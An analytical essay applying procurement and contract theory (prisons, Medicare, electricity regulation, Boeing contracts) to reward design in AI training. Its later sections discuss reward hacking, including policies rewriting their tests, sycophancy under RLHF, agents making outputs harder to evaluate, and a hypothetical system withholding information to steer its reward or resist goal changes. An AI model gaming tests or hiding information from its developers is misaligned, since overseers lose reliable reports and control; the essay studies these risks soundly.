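Brazil opened its first outsourced prison in 1999 and had 14 by 2007. The government builds the prison, guards the perimeter and appoints the warden. A company provides the internal guards, meals, education, and medical and legal help. It receives a fixed payment based on the prison's size, not the number of inmates, so it has no financial reason to keep anyone longer.

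*Private Operation with Public Supervision*, by Cabral, Lazzarini and Azevedo, compares public and outsourced prisons using data from 13 prisons in the state of Paraná from 2001 to 2006 and case studies of two prisons in Bahia. The outsourced prisons cost less and did better on order, security and services to inmates, even after controlling for differences in buildings and inmates. The published version (2010) describes their quality more cautiously as similar or improved.

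Cabral and colleagues attribute the result to the warden, who can stop the company from saving money in harmful ways. But the company could bribe the warden to allow them. In their model, a warden who takes bribes risks losing the job. Let w be the warden's monthly pay, after subtracting the effort of supervision, μ the chance of dismissal after taking a bribe, and δ the weight that the warden gives to the following month. An honest warden can expect future pay worth δw/(1 − δ), so it pays to refuse any bribe smaller than

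μδw/(1 − δ).

If w is $1,000, δ is 0.9 and μ is 0.2, the limit is $1,800. If scandals rarely come to light and μ is 0.05, the limit falls to $450. Public supervision therefore works only if its failures are likely to come to light.

The Brazilian findings fit the 1997 model quite well, although Cabral and colleagues present them as evidence against the expected trade-off between cost and quality. In that model, the harm comes from the private manager's right to make savings without permission, and the Brazilian arrangement removes that right.

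Thirteen prisons in one state is a small sample, and the government may have outsourced the ones that were easiest to run. *Private Entrepreneurs in Public Services*, a later study by the same researchers, helps with the second problem because it follows prisons that the government outsourced and then took back. It too found no evidence that outsourcing had reduced quality.

Brazil has since tried a different kind of contract. Filter's *In Brazil, New Era of Private Prisons as Feds Auction Contracts* reports on an auction in Rio Grande do Sul for a contract to build a 1,200-bed prison and run it for 30 years. The only bidder proposed a charge per prisoner. The contract combines building with operation, which Hart had tentatively advised against for prisons.

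France also combines private services with public management, but pays on a cost-plus basis. Kantorowicz cites a French Court of Auditors finding that these prisons cost 8 to 33 percent more than comparable public ones between 1999 and 2003, and says that they provided better services. This is what one would expect if the companies had no reason to save money and some motive to do good work. But the warden and guards were public employees, so the payment rule was not the only difference from an American private prison. Cabral and Saussier, in *Organizing prisons through public-private partnerships*, likewise argue that the differences in efficiency between Brazil, France and the United States depend on contract incentives and the division of decision rights as well as ownership.

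### What the evidence says about the model

In the 1997 model, the best owner depends on the savings, the harm they do, the value of improvements and λ, which measures how hard a public manager is to replace. Of these, the studies provide the most evidence on savings, but they mainly measure what the government paid. An operator that finds a saving after signing the contract keeps it as profit, so the 10 percent estimate may miss some of the savings in the model.

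Most evidence on harm consists of counts of injuries, phones or new offences, which are difficult to compare with dollars saved. The Florida study comes closest to allowing a comparison. If its for-profit facilities really cost the state more in later confinement than they saved over nonprofit ones, the harm exceeded the saving, contrary to what Hart and colleagues assumed. For-profit facilities compare less badly with state ones. If the chance of returning after each release is 55 percent for for-profit facilities and 49.7 percent for state ones, the extra confinement costs about $5,600, while the saving is $11,563. The harm is then about 50 cents per dollar saved, not counting any harm to victims.

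In the earlier worked example, 50 cents of harm would favour public management if λ were 1 and private management if λ were 0.5. The estimate of harm therefore isn't enough to choose between them without λ, which none of these studies measures. The studies don't isolate the value of improvements either, because injury and reoffending rates combine the effects of harmful savings and useful improvements. For example, Brazil's outsourced prisons may have done well because the companies made useful improvements or because the wardens blocked harmful savings.

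## What happened in hospitals, utilities and weapons programmes

Most of the prison studies compare different kinds of operator under similar payment rules. Medicare, the US federal insurance programme for the elderly, allows a comparison of the same operators under different payment rules. In 1983 the government stopped reimbursing hospitals for the cost of treating each Medicare patient and began to pay a fixed price per case.

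### Medicare's fixed price

Under the old rules, hospitals received more money for each extra day or test. The new Prospective Payment System sorts admissions into diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) and pays the same sum for each admission in a group, however long the patient stays.

Contract power therefore rose from about 0 to about 1 for Medicare patients, who bring in roughly 30 percent of hospital revenue according to Newhouse (1996), in *Reimbursing Health Plans and Health Providers*. It stayed below 1 in places because Medicare pays extra for very expensive cases and some DRGs depend on which procedure the hospital performs.

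Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, studied what happened to patients. Draper, Rogers and colleagues (2006) explain in *Effects of Medicare's Prospective Payment System on the Quality of Hospital Care* that they couldn't run an experiment because the whole country switched to the new payment system at once. They instead collected the records of 16,758 patients from 300 hospitals in five states, half from 1981–82 and half from 1985–86. All the patients had heart failure, a heart attack, pneumonia, a broken hip or a stroke, and the researchers adjusted for how sick they were on arrival.

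Kahn, Keeler and colleagues (1990), in *Comparing Outcomes of Care Before and After Implementation*, report the outcomes for 14,012 of these patients. The average stay fell by 24 percent. Deaths in hospital fell from 16.1 to 12.6 percent, but that overstates the improvement, since patients who leave sooner spend less time in hospital, where their deaths would be counted. Deaths within 30 days of admission, wherever they occurred, fell by only 1.1 percentage points. Deaths within 180 days hardly changed, at 29.6 percent before the reform and 29.0 percent after.

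The care itself seemed to get better. In *Changes in quality of care for five diseases measured by implicit review* (1990), physicians judged the treatment of 1,366 patients. They rated it poor or very poor for 25 percent of patients treated before the reform and 12 percent of those treated after. The fixed price probably didn't cause the improvement. In *Quality of Care Before and After Implementation of the DRG-based Prospective Payment* (1990), Rogers, Draper and colleagues found that care had begun to improve before 1983 and continued to do so. Without a control group, it is hard to tell whether care would have improved faster under the old rules.

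One result did get worse: the share of patients who left hospital in an unstable condition rose by 3 percentage points, or 22 percent, which implies a rise from about 14 to 17 percent. Rogers and colleagues attribute this to the fixed price. Among patients who went home, the number in an unstable condition rose by 43 percent. Of the patients who left unstable, 16 percent died within 90 days, compared with 10 percent of the others. Even if leaving too early caused that entire difference, the 3-point rise would mean about one more death for every 550 patients. The true number is probably smaller, because patients who left unstable may have been more likely to die anyway.

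Sending patients home too early is the closest thing to shading in these data, and it also moved some of the cost elsewhere. Neu and Harrison (1988), in *Posthospital Care Before and After the Medicare Prospective Payment System*, linked hospital bills to later ones and found that nursing and home care were replacing the last few days in hospital. Medicare paid for much of that care separately, so the shorter stays saved it less than the hospital figures suggest. The bills also leave out the unpaid care that families gave unstable patients at home.

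### Earlier deaths where the price fell

Much besides the payment rule changed in medicine between 1981 and 1986. Cutler (1995), in *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes under Prospective Payment*, partly avoided this problem by comparing hospitals with one another. Every hospital lost the extra payment for extra care, but the reform also changed the average price each hospital received, lowering it for some.

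At hospitals whose average price fell, a larger share of deaths came in hospital or soon after discharge. By a year after discharge, the difference had disappeared. The lower price seems to have brought forward the deaths of people who would have died within the year. A study that measured mortality only at one year would have missed this harm.

All of these hospitals ended up with the same contract power, so the earlier deaths were associated with a lower price rather than a fixed one. A hospital on cost-plus never faces this problem because it can't lose money on a patient, but a generous fixed price might avoid it too.

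Cutler did find that hospitals readmitted more patients after they lost payment for extra care. He attributes this to changes in hospital accounting, since patients don't seem to have been sicker. A hospital paid per admission earns more if it counts one long illness as two stays. Newhouse reports that when the new system began, hospitals also started to record more severe illnesses for patients much like those they had treated before, and so collected higher payments. Both responses look more like misreporting than like a cut in the quality of care.

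### Why patients didn't do worse

American hospitals could cut a good deal of care without losing anything of value, because some of what they had been providing was not useful. Newhouse cites a 1987 study of three common procedures, which found that between a sixth and a third of those performed did the patient no good or did harm. If all the care had been useful, hospitals would have had to harm patients to save a quarter of their bed-days.

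Doctors also stood between the hospital's accounts and the patient. Randall Ellis and Thomas McGuire (1986) built a model around this, which Newhouse summarises. Suppose the hospital bears a share b of the cost of a treatment, and the doctor gives a dollar of hospital profit w times the weight of a dollar of benefit to the patient. The doctor then orders the treatment if

benefit > w·b·cost.

A doctor should order a test whenever its benefit to the patient exceeds its cost. If the doctor puts w times as much weight on the hospital's profit as on the patient's benefit, this requires the hospital to bear a share b = 1/w of the cost. Under a fixed price the hospital bears the full cost, so a doctor who weighs the two equally (w = 1) makes the right choices. If w is 2, the doctor counts the cost of a $300 test as $600 and refuses it even when it is worth $500 to the patient. In that case the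 hospital should bear only half of its costs.

Medicare's reform left doctors well placed to resist. The hospital received a fixed price, but many doctors still charged a fee for each service, so they lost no income by ordering another test. Putting doctors on a fixed price too might have had a different result, but the RAND figures can't be used to predict it.

### Choosing cheaper patients

Hospitals on a fixed price may also avoid expensive patients, which Newhouse calls selection. He found only a modest amount of it. Medicare's early payments mostly exceeded the average cost of a case, and about 40 percent of beds were empty, so hospitals had little reason to turn anyone away. The law also forbade them to "dump" unprofitable patients, and the doctors who decided on admissions earned more from sicker patients. Still, there were some signs of selection. Patients likely to need a long stay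 went disproportionately to institutions exempt from the new system. Hospitals also admitted many fewer patients for medical treatment and more for surgery, in line with the prices.

Selection was much stronger where the fixed price covered a whole year of care. Medicare let its members join a health maintenance organisation (HMO), which provides all of a person's care for a fixed monthly sum. In a 1990 study of 98 HMOs, Jerrold Hill and Randall Brown found that people who joined had cost Medicare 23 percent less in the year before joining than people who stayed out, after allowing for age, sex, county and a few other characteristics. Newhouse considers their study among the most convincing.

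Medicare paid the HMOs 95 percent of its average cost for people with the same characteristics as each member. If the new members had continued to cost 23 percent less than that average, Medicare would have spent only $77 on them itself for every $95 it paid the HMOs. It would therefore have been losing $18 on every $100 of average cost, although it appeared to be saving $5. An HMO could make that $18 in profit without treating anyone more efficiently.

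The same study shows how selection can be mistaken for quality. Hill and Brown had death rates for 83 of the HMOs. In all 83, members were less likely to die in the following year than comparable people outside the HMO, by 25 percent on average. Newhouse thinks this is much more likely to be because healthier people had joined than because the HMOs gave better care.

Medicare could have adjusted its prices more finely, but Newhouse doubts that this would have helped much. Perhaps 20 to 25 percent of the variation in people's annual medical spending is predictable, while age and sex explain only about 1 percent. A plan that knows slightly more than the payer can still attract profitable members without refusing anyone, by hiring plenty of paediatricians and very few cancer specialists and letting people choose their plan.

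### Price caps and power cuts

Electricity customers can't move to another set of wires, so regulators limit what the local network may charge. Under cost-of-service regulation, the price follows the company's costs, much as in a cost-plus contract. Under a price cap, the regulator sets a starting price and lets it rise each year by RPI − X, where RPI is the rate of inflation and X is an allowance for higher productivity. The company keeps whatever it saves until the regulator sets a new cap.

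*Incentive Regulation in Theory and Practice* (Joskow 2014) describes how Ofgem, the British regulator, set caps for 14 distribution networks and reset them every five years. (Joskow was a director of National Grid, which owns the transmission network in England and Wales, until 2007.) A company that found a way to save £1 million a year at the start of the first year kept £5 million before the reset, but one that found it at the start of the fourth year kept only £2 million. Companies made their greatest efforts early in the five-year period. In 2004, Ofgem promised to let them keep any saving for five full years.

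A company under a cap can also save money by delaying tree trimming near its lines, and the lines may not come down until after the next review. Joskow adds that the company may then hope to cite the failures to argue for a higher price.

British regulators therefore tied payments to the aspects of quality they could measure. By 2004, these included the number and length of power cuts, repairs after storms and how companies answered the telephone. A company could lose up to 4 percent of its revenue in total. Joskow writes that "nobody really knows" whether this is the right amount.

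The prices for each power cut were also rather arbitrary. Ofgem had surveyed customers about what reliability was worth to them, but it calculated the prices by dividing the revenue it wanted to put at risk by the width of a band around each company's target. In 2005–06, one more interruption per 100 customers cost EDF's London network £0.29 million and WPD's South Wales network £0.07 million. Part of the gap reflects network size, since one more interruption per 100 customers affects more people in a larger network. But if trimming fewer trees saved either network £0.2 million and caused that same increase in interruptions, South Wales would gain from it and London would not, leaving aside the separate payment for minutes lost.

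Customers who lost power for more than 24 hours in normal weather could claim £50. For a household that uses 20 kilowatt-hours a day, this comes to £2.50 for each kilowatt-hour lost in a day. Joskow can't tell where that figure came from either.

Investment was harder to regulate, because a company that fails to replace an old cable looks thrifty for years. In 2004, Ofgem offered each company a menu of investment budgets. Joskow calls this the most direct application he has seen of Laffont and Tirole's menu. Companies that accepted a budget close to the figure Ofgem's consultant recommended kept a larger share of any underspending. The table sets the consultant's figure at 100 and gives the company's reward or penalty on the same scale.

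| What the company actually spends | Chose 100 (b = 0.40) | Chose 115 (b = 0.33) | Chose 130 (b = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +4.5 | +4.0 | +2.4 |
| 115 | −1.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| 130 | −7.5 | −5.8 | −5.1 |

In every row, the company does best if it chose the budget that matches its actual spending, so it has no reason to exaggerate its needs. But a company can spend less by running a project well or by not replacing a cable, and it earns the same under the menu either way. Ofgem kept the right to take back investment savings that came from cutting the service, which meant judging them case by case. Joskow compares this to spending reviews under traditional American regulation. The menu also left b lower for investment than for running costs. A company could therefore gain by recording running costs as investment, so Ofgem had to tighten the definitions.

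Evidence from other countries suggests that the quality payments matter, but all of it is weaker than the hospital data. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Ontario's Failed Experiment (Part 1)* (2009) reports that reliability declined in Ontario, Canada, after ten years of incentive regulation. The article covers one province without a comparison group, and networks also become less reliable as they age.

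*Regulatory impact on Quality of Electricity Distribution Services* (Weiss, Ravillard and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 distributors in Latin America and the Caribbean between 2003 and 2019. After regulators introduced financial incentives for quality, the average duration of power cuts fell by 40 percent and their frequency by 45 percent. Other reforms or new equipment may explain some of the improvement, but the drop is large enough to suggest that companies can greatly reduce power cuts when they are paid to.

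### A tanker and a space capsule

Hospitals and electricity networks know roughly what their work will cost, but the developer of a new aircraft may not. In 2011, the US Air Force hired Boeing to develop the KC-46, a tanker that refuels other aircraft in flight, under a fixed-price incentive contract with a ceiling of $4.9 billion. Boeing had to pay all costs above the ceiling. It has since recorded losses of more than $7 billion on the tanker, including losses on production. The contract called for 18 aircraft by August 2017, but Boeing didn't deliver the first until January 2019.

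The Air Force also accepted the tankers with serious faults. The crew steer the refuelling boom by watching it through cameras, and the picture was poor in some kinds of light. Boeing agreed to replace the system at its own expense. The boom itself was too stiff for the A-10, a slow attack aircraft, but it met the specification the Air Force had approved, so the Air Force paid for the redesign. This looks more like a gap in the specification than like shading, because a stiff boom doesn't obviously save the builder money. Bajari and Tadelis would expect the buyer to pay extra to close such a gap.

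NASA's contracts for carrying astronauts come closer to a comparison. In 2014, NASA gave Boeing a fixed-price contract worth $4.2 billion and SpaceX one worth $2.6 billion for the same job. SpaceX first carried astronauts in 2020. Boeing's Starliner capsule first did so in June 2024, but several thrusters failed and helium leaked on that flight. NASA brought the capsule home empty, and its two astronauts returned with SpaceX the following March. Boeing has lost about $2 billion on the project.

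The payment rule was the same for both companies, so it can't explain why one did so much better. Neither case includes a similar cost-plus project for comparison, and cost-plus projects also run late. The two Boeing contracts do show that a fixed price can protect the buyer's budget without getting the work done on time. Boeing absorbed the overruns while the customers waited, and it had to pay to fix most of the faults that came to light.

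Cost-plus contracts can lead to too much quality in defence, as with the navy's engine. In William Rogerson's work on the subject, which Newhouse mentions alongside his model of hospitals, the Department of Defense cares about a weapon's quality, while Congress also cares about its cost.

American policy now favours fixed prices, but the executive order of April 2026 exempts research and development, so the preference does not apply to development projects like these.

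### When quality held

How much waste a seller can cut seems to matter a great deal. Hospitals could save money by shortening stays and dropping useless procedures, but Boeing had no similar savings to make on the tanker. Once a job costs more than the price, the seller has to take the loss, take longer or deliver something worse, and Boeing did some of each.

Measured standards were associated with better quality in electricity, where power cuts are easy to count. They can't be the whole explanation, because hospital mortality didn't rise even though Medicare didn't pay hospitals for keeping people alive. Doctors had their own reasons for watching mortality. Patients' condition was worse at discharge, when the hospital's responsibility ended and someone else's began. An electricity company that stops trimming trees takes advantage of a similar gap between price reviews.

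The effect of repeat business is harder to assess. Boeing hoped to sell more aircraft to the Air Force and more flights to NASA, which may be why it kept spending on both projects long after they had become unprofitable. An electricity network keeps its customers however it performs, so the regulator has to rely more on payments to discipline it.

The level of the price may have mattered as much as the fact that it was fixed. Cutler found that patients died sooner at hospitals whose average price had fallen, and the troubled tanker contract had a ceiling far below what the work turned out to cost. A buyer who blames the fixed price in such cases might switch to cost-plus when a higher fixed price would have been enough. But a higher price would leave low-cost sellers a larger information rent.

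## Which parts of the contract theory apply to training an AI system

A developer who trains a policy never has to leave it an information rent, because the reward is only a number in the training algorithm and the policy doesn't keep it. Economists developed contract theory for sellers who keep what they earn and can turn down a bad offer, so some of its arguments don't apply to training and others apply with changes.

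### Nothing to refuse and nothing to renegotiate

Laffont and Tirole's buyer shares costs to reduce the rent of a seller that knows its own costs and can walk away. A developer may know as little as that buyer, since it often can't tell beforehand whether a problem will be easy for a policy. But a policy needs no minimum payoff to take part in training, so the developer's ignorance doesn't force it to give the policy rent. The 1986 reason for weaker incentives therefore doesn't apply. In the formula for the best cost share b, removing the cost of rent means setting λ to zero, which makes b equal to 1 for every firm.

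Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer had a different reason, which was that it had to pay a risk-averse worker extra for bearing risk. That reason doesn't apply to training an AI system either. A noisy reward slows training, but the policy doesn't need to be compensated for the noise.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* explains that when hidden costs are the only obstacle and the seller can afford the price, the buyer can sell the project to the seller, who then collects all the returns and has every reason to make the right decisions. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a reward equal to everything people value. In the paper's example, the developer of a program that tags photographs on a social network might also reward it for the size of the network, the network's advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. The owner of a firm receives such returns through the market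 without anyone having to define them, but a training program has to calculate them and trace them back to particular outputs. The developer therefore still has the original problem of unpriced quality.

The lack of renegotiation in training is a greater loss. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's private manager earned half the value of any improvement because the government had to bargain with her to get it. A policy gets the same score for unusually clear code as for muddled code, provided both pass the tests. In the earlier example, the private manager made improvements worth 4 with an effort of 1. If she had earned nothing for them, she would have made none, and total surplus would have fallen from 5 to 2 when savings did mild harm and from 1 to −2 when they did severe harm.

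The developer can still change the reward later or discard the policy, normally without having to bargain for permission. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* considers an exception, a "strongly strategic" system that withholds information to influence its next reward, or that a developer would have to buy out before changing its goals. Such a system would bring hidden information and renegotiation back into the problem. The paper calls this part of its analysis speculative.

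Contractors also have motives of their own, which the earlier examples represented by k. The same paper describes a worker and a robot that each have to carry boxes across a room. Neither the worker's contract nor the robot's reward mentions a vase that later appears in their path. The worker walks around it because law, reputation and shame supply the missing term, while the robot knocks it over. A language model differs somewhat from the robot because it learns from a great deal of human writing before it receives any reward. The habits it starts with can act as k and lead it to take care where the reward doesn't require it, unless training makes those habits rarer.

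### What plays the part of cost

A contractor on a fixed price skimps on quality to save money, but in training the developer pays for the computing. A plain pass/fail reward also gives a long answer the same score as a short one. In terms of cost, training therefore looks like a cost-plus contract, with a contract power of zero.

A length penalty changes that. If the reward is

r = v − bL

where v is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and L is the length of the output, then b charges the policy for length much as a contract charges a seller for costs. The penalty favours shorter outputs whether the missing words were padding or the comments that made the code readable.

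Limits on the policy can have a similar effect without any penalty. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, describe an output by how much it has of each of several characteristics, and cap the total with a budget for computing. They add constraints for limited ability: a model may be unable to avoid false statements, for example, without getting worse at something else. They compare these constraints to substitutes and complements among a worker's tasks. The reward in their model depends on broad features that can lump several characteristics together. Suppose a thorough repair and a quick patch both raise the same test score, but the patch raises it twice as much for each unit of budget. The whole budget then goes on the patch. Doubling the budget doesn't help, because in this model a larger budget increases the amount of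 output without changing which mixtures a reward can produce. (The rewards in their model come from prompts, but a training reward that lumps characteristics together would have the same weakness.)

Improving unmeasured quality often doesn't reduce the reward. For example, adding a few helpful comments doesn't lower the reward if the answer fits easily within the length limit and there is no penalty for length. Training can still lower quality in these cases.

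### How quality can fall when it costs nothing

The usual objective is to maximise

E[r] − τ·KL(π‖π₀)

where E[r] is the average reward of the policy π, π₀ is the policy at the start, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities have moved. The number τ sets the penalty for moving. The solution is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/τ)

so the ideal result of training multiplies the starting probability of each output y by exp(r/τ) and then rescales everything to add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that no other policy does as well.

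Let q be some unpriced quality, such as readability. A small increase in 1/τ, which means stronger optimisation, raises the probability of outputs with above-average reward and lowers the rest, each in proportion to its distance from the average. The average of q therefore changes at the rate

dE[q]/d(1/τ) = E[qr] − E[q]·E[r] = Cov(q, r)

which is the covariance of quality and reward among the policy's current outputs. If good scores tend to go with careful work, care increases. If they tend to go with sloppy work, care declines, although nobody has saved anything by being sloppy.

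For larger changes, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that the total change in any attribute equals its covariance with exp(r/τ) in the starting model, divided by the average of exp(r/τ). The paper is about models telling users what they want to hear, but the proof applies equally to code readability.

In this example with invented figures, a policy writes code that is either careful or sloppy and that either passes or fails its tests. In both mixes below, 40 percent of outputs pass at the start and half are careful.

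| Type of output | Mix A | Mix B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, careful | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Pass, sloppy | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Fail, careful | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Fail, sloppy | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Covariance of care and passing | −0.10 | +0.10 |

Training multiplies the weight of every passing output by the same number, exp(1/τ), and doesn't change the weights of failing outputs. If that number is 6, the weights in mix A become 0.60, 1.80, 0.40 and 0.20, which add up to 3. Passing outputs now have 2.4 of that total, or 80 percent, and careful outputs have 1.0, or 33 percent.

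| Pass rate | Multiple, exp(1/τ) | Careful outputs, mix A | Careful outputs, mix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 6 | 33% | 67% |
| 95% | 28.5 | 27% | 73% |
| 100% | no limit | 25% | 75% |

The same reward halves the share of careful work in one case and raises it by half in the other. In both cases, the share stops changing once every output passes. In mix A, a quarter of the passing outputs are careful at both the start and the end.

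Care and passing behave like substitutes in mix A and like complements in mix B, with 1/τ as the strength of the incentive. The mechanism isn't quite the same as in contract theory, because care doesn't have to increase the effort needed to pass. They act as substitutes whenever careful outputs pass less often than sloppy ones. That may happen for a reason economists would recognise, such as the policy running out of room after writing long comments. It may also be an accident of the data, for instance if the careful programmers the policy learned from were using an older version of the software.

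A length penalty can reverse the rise in careful outputs in mix B. If careful outputs are longer and so lose 0.2 of reward, their share still rises at 1/τ = 1.8, but to 58 percent instead of 67. It is back to 52 percent at 1/τ = 5 and only 5 percent at 1/τ = 20. The share falls because, once nearly all outputs pass, they differ in reward only by length.

The covariance has to be measured separately for each prompt, because training changes the answers but not the prompts. Suppose a policy gets an easy problem and a hard one equally often. On the easy one, 60 percent of answers pass and are careful, 30 percent pass and are sloppy, and 10 percent fail and are careful. On the hard one, 10 percent pass and are sloppy, 30 percent fail and are careful, and 60 percent fail and are sloppy. The covariance is negative on each problem, but pooling the two makes it positive, as in mix B, because 60 percent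 of all passing answers are careful, compared with 40 percent of failing ones. If only the passing answers remained, the careful share would fall from 70 to 67 percent on the easy problem and from 30 percent to zero on the hard one.

Real training may not reach the formula's solution, because what a policy learns on one prompt affects its answers to others and because runs can go wrong. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its exact size.

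### Does an incomplete reward always do harm?

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* draws from Holmstrom and Milgrom the lesson that concentrating on the measurable task *may* damage the others. For example, designers of a self-driving car might need to reward speed less strongly than they could, so that a much less reliable reward for cooperative driving still has some effect. The covariance result supports saying only "may", because weaker optimisation preserves care in mix A but reduces it in mix B.

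Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a much stronger conclusion. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world that draw on the same limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. A robot maximises a proxy, an objective that covers only some of these attributes and rises whenever one of them increases. If the process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could reduce that attribute a little and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

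Their example is a system that recommends content. People value the sum of advertising revenue, meaningful engagement, diversity and community well-being. None of the four can go below zero, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the levels start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement might pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, which gives the best possible total of 20, but it ends at about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1.

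Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the outcome can be arbitrarily bad. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The missing attributes must also be able to fall far enough.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak to guarantee harm, because a minimum level of the attribute missing from the proxy may prevent it. In Neth's example, people value x + y, the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. Maximising x alone leads to a total of about 4.25, which is worse than starting at 3 and 3 but better than starting at 2 and 2. The condition is too strong because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a proxy can do harm in those cases too. Neth proposes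 a simpler test, which requires that the current world has some of a missing attribute and that any possible world with as little of it as possible would be worse. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing, at least in the long run.

Neth's test is easy to apply to code, since most users would rather keep the starting model than have a better one whose code nobody can read. But the test relies on a theorem that attributes missing from the proxy fall to their minimum, and the theorem requires a proxy that can always increase. A pass/fail score can't increase once the tests pass, so making the code less readable then gains nothing, and in mix A the careful share stopped at 25 percent. The theorem becomes relevant again when the developer adds a length penalty, because the policy is then rewarded for every unneeded word it cuts. The theorem also requires readability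 and correctness to compete for the same resources, which they don't always do.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI systems. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the agent responds to the evaluation and has a fixed budget of effort. The agent weights each scored dimension by a mix of its reward and its true value to the developer, and each unscored dimension by only part of its true value. Wang and Huang prove that the agent then puts less effort into unscored dimensions than would be best.

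Suppose two dimensions of quality are equally valuable, but the reward scores only one. Suppose also that returns diminish in such a way that the best effort on each dimension is proportional to the square of its weight. The best division of effort is then half and half. If the agent puts equal weight on the reward and on the developer's true objective, and the reward gives the scored dimension its true value of 1, the agent's weights are 1 for the scored dimension and 0.5 for the unscored one. The agent then puts 80 percent of its effort into the scored dimension and 20 percent into the other.

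The result is a comparison with the best possible allocation, so it doesn't show that training makes anything worse. If the agent put only a tenth of its budget into each dimension before training and wasted the rest, training has doubled its effort on the unscored dimension. The model also assumes that each dimension depends only on the effort put into it. Wang and Huang acknowledge that effort on a scored dimension may improve an unscored one, and argue that this reduces the distortion without removing it. That is fair for the outcome as a whole, but a particular unscored quality could end up above its level in the best allocation if it is a by-product of something the training rewards too heavily.

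One of their corollaries, that a scored dimension gets too little effort whenever its reward is below its true value, is wrong as stated. In the example, halving that reward to 0.5 makes the two weights 0.75 and 0.5, and the scored dimension still receives 69 percent of the effort. The agent has a fixed budget of effort and divides it according to the ratio of the weights, not their absolute size. A developer who used the corollary to find neglected dimensions would sometimes pick the wrong ones.

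Wang and Huang also predict that the problem will grow as AI systems use more tools, because the tools have to work together as well as separately. If every pair interacts, 5 tools create at least 15 dimensions of quality and 20 tools create at least 210. An evaluator who can check two dimensions per tool covers at most two thirds of them with 5 tools and less than a fifth with 20. Wang and Huang argue that one test of the final result could not cover all the interactions, because a single score gives only one dimension of feedback. But a single score can depend on many dimensions. The agent in their own model maximises one number, the weighted sum of its scores, and a program that calls its tools in the wrong order will often fail a test of the result.

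### When the check is the goal

Some tasks have almost none of the incompleteness that all these arguments assume. A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step is valid, so a developer who only wants to know whether a theorem is true needs nothing more than a pass. Quality and reward are then the same variable, and the covariance of a variable with itself can't be negative, so stronger optimisation can't reduce quality. Wang and Huang accept that their framework doesn't apply when the evaluation covers every dimension, and they mention formal verification as a possible example.

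Pass/fail checks have another advantage over learned judges, the models that predict human preferences, because a program that awards only 0 or 1 can't give an extreme score. A learned judge may mistakenly give a few strange outputs enormously high scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty doesn't solve this problem when such errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that extreme ones are not rare enough. In the illustration, going from a 40 percent pass rate to 100 percent requires a KL divergence of only ln(1/0.4), or about 0.92, and moving further from the starting model can't raise the score.

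The case for verifiable rewards is strong on the right tasks, but it weakens when users also want something the checker doesn't measure. A mathematician may want a proof that explains why the theorem is true, but a proof checker doesn't score explanations. It also can't detect that someone has formalised the wrong theorem. Hidden tests for code measure even less of what users want, because they check correctness only in part.

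### Shading and reward hacking

Shading and reward hacking need different fixes. A developer can stop one kind of reward hacking by preventing a policy from rewriting its tests, but this doesn't prevent shading, because correct but unreadable code will still pass them.

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, compare firms with learning systems and explain that shading is so common because anyone who maximises something under explicit rules tends to end up at the boundary of what the rules allow. To test whether a law constrains a firm, they suggest asking whether the firm could make more profit without it. If so, the firm was operating at the law's limit. Their mathematical argument covers linear problems, and they note that the solution to other problems may lie well inside the boundary. A pass/fail reward with no cost term is such a case, because a policy can pass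 the tests comfortably without losing any reward.

Wang and Huang use "reward hacking" for both problems, but their main theorem is about shading. They later draw a related distinction between an agent that shifts effort within a fixed evaluation and one that makes its outputs harder to evaluate. They conjecture, but say they have not proved, that agents switch to making their outputs harder to evaluate above some level of capability, after which a more capable agent might serve the developer worse.

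Under the tilt formula, careful work may become more or less common, depending on the covariance, but a hack that always passes can only become more common, since it passes at least as often as the average output. Hacking should be worst on problems where honest success is rare. If 1 percent of the starting outputs alter the tests successfully and 40 percent of all outputs pass, hacks make up 2.5 percent once every output passes. If only 2 percent pass at the start, the same 1 percent grows to half of all outputs.

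Some cases are hard to classify as hacking or not. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI's system scored points by circling the same targets without finishing the race. This was hacking if the points were meant to measure racing. A program that passes every test without cheating but fails on an unusual input has done part of the task, and whether it counts as a hack depends on what the developer meant the tests to show.

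### Predictions that could fail

1. Without a length penalty, each unpriced quality should move towards the level it had among passing outputs before training, prompt by prompt. This would be wrong if readability fell on prompts where the passing outputs had been the more readable ones.

2. Under the same reward, quality *among passing outputs* should stay roughly constant, so that the overall average moves in a straight line with the pass rate. If passing outputs themselves got steadily worse, the policy would have to be facing some hidden cost or carrying over habits from other prompts.

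3. A length penalty should reduce the qualities that take extra words, and should go on reducing them after the pass rate has levelled off. If it removed only padding, the comparison with a cost-cutting contractor would be misleading.

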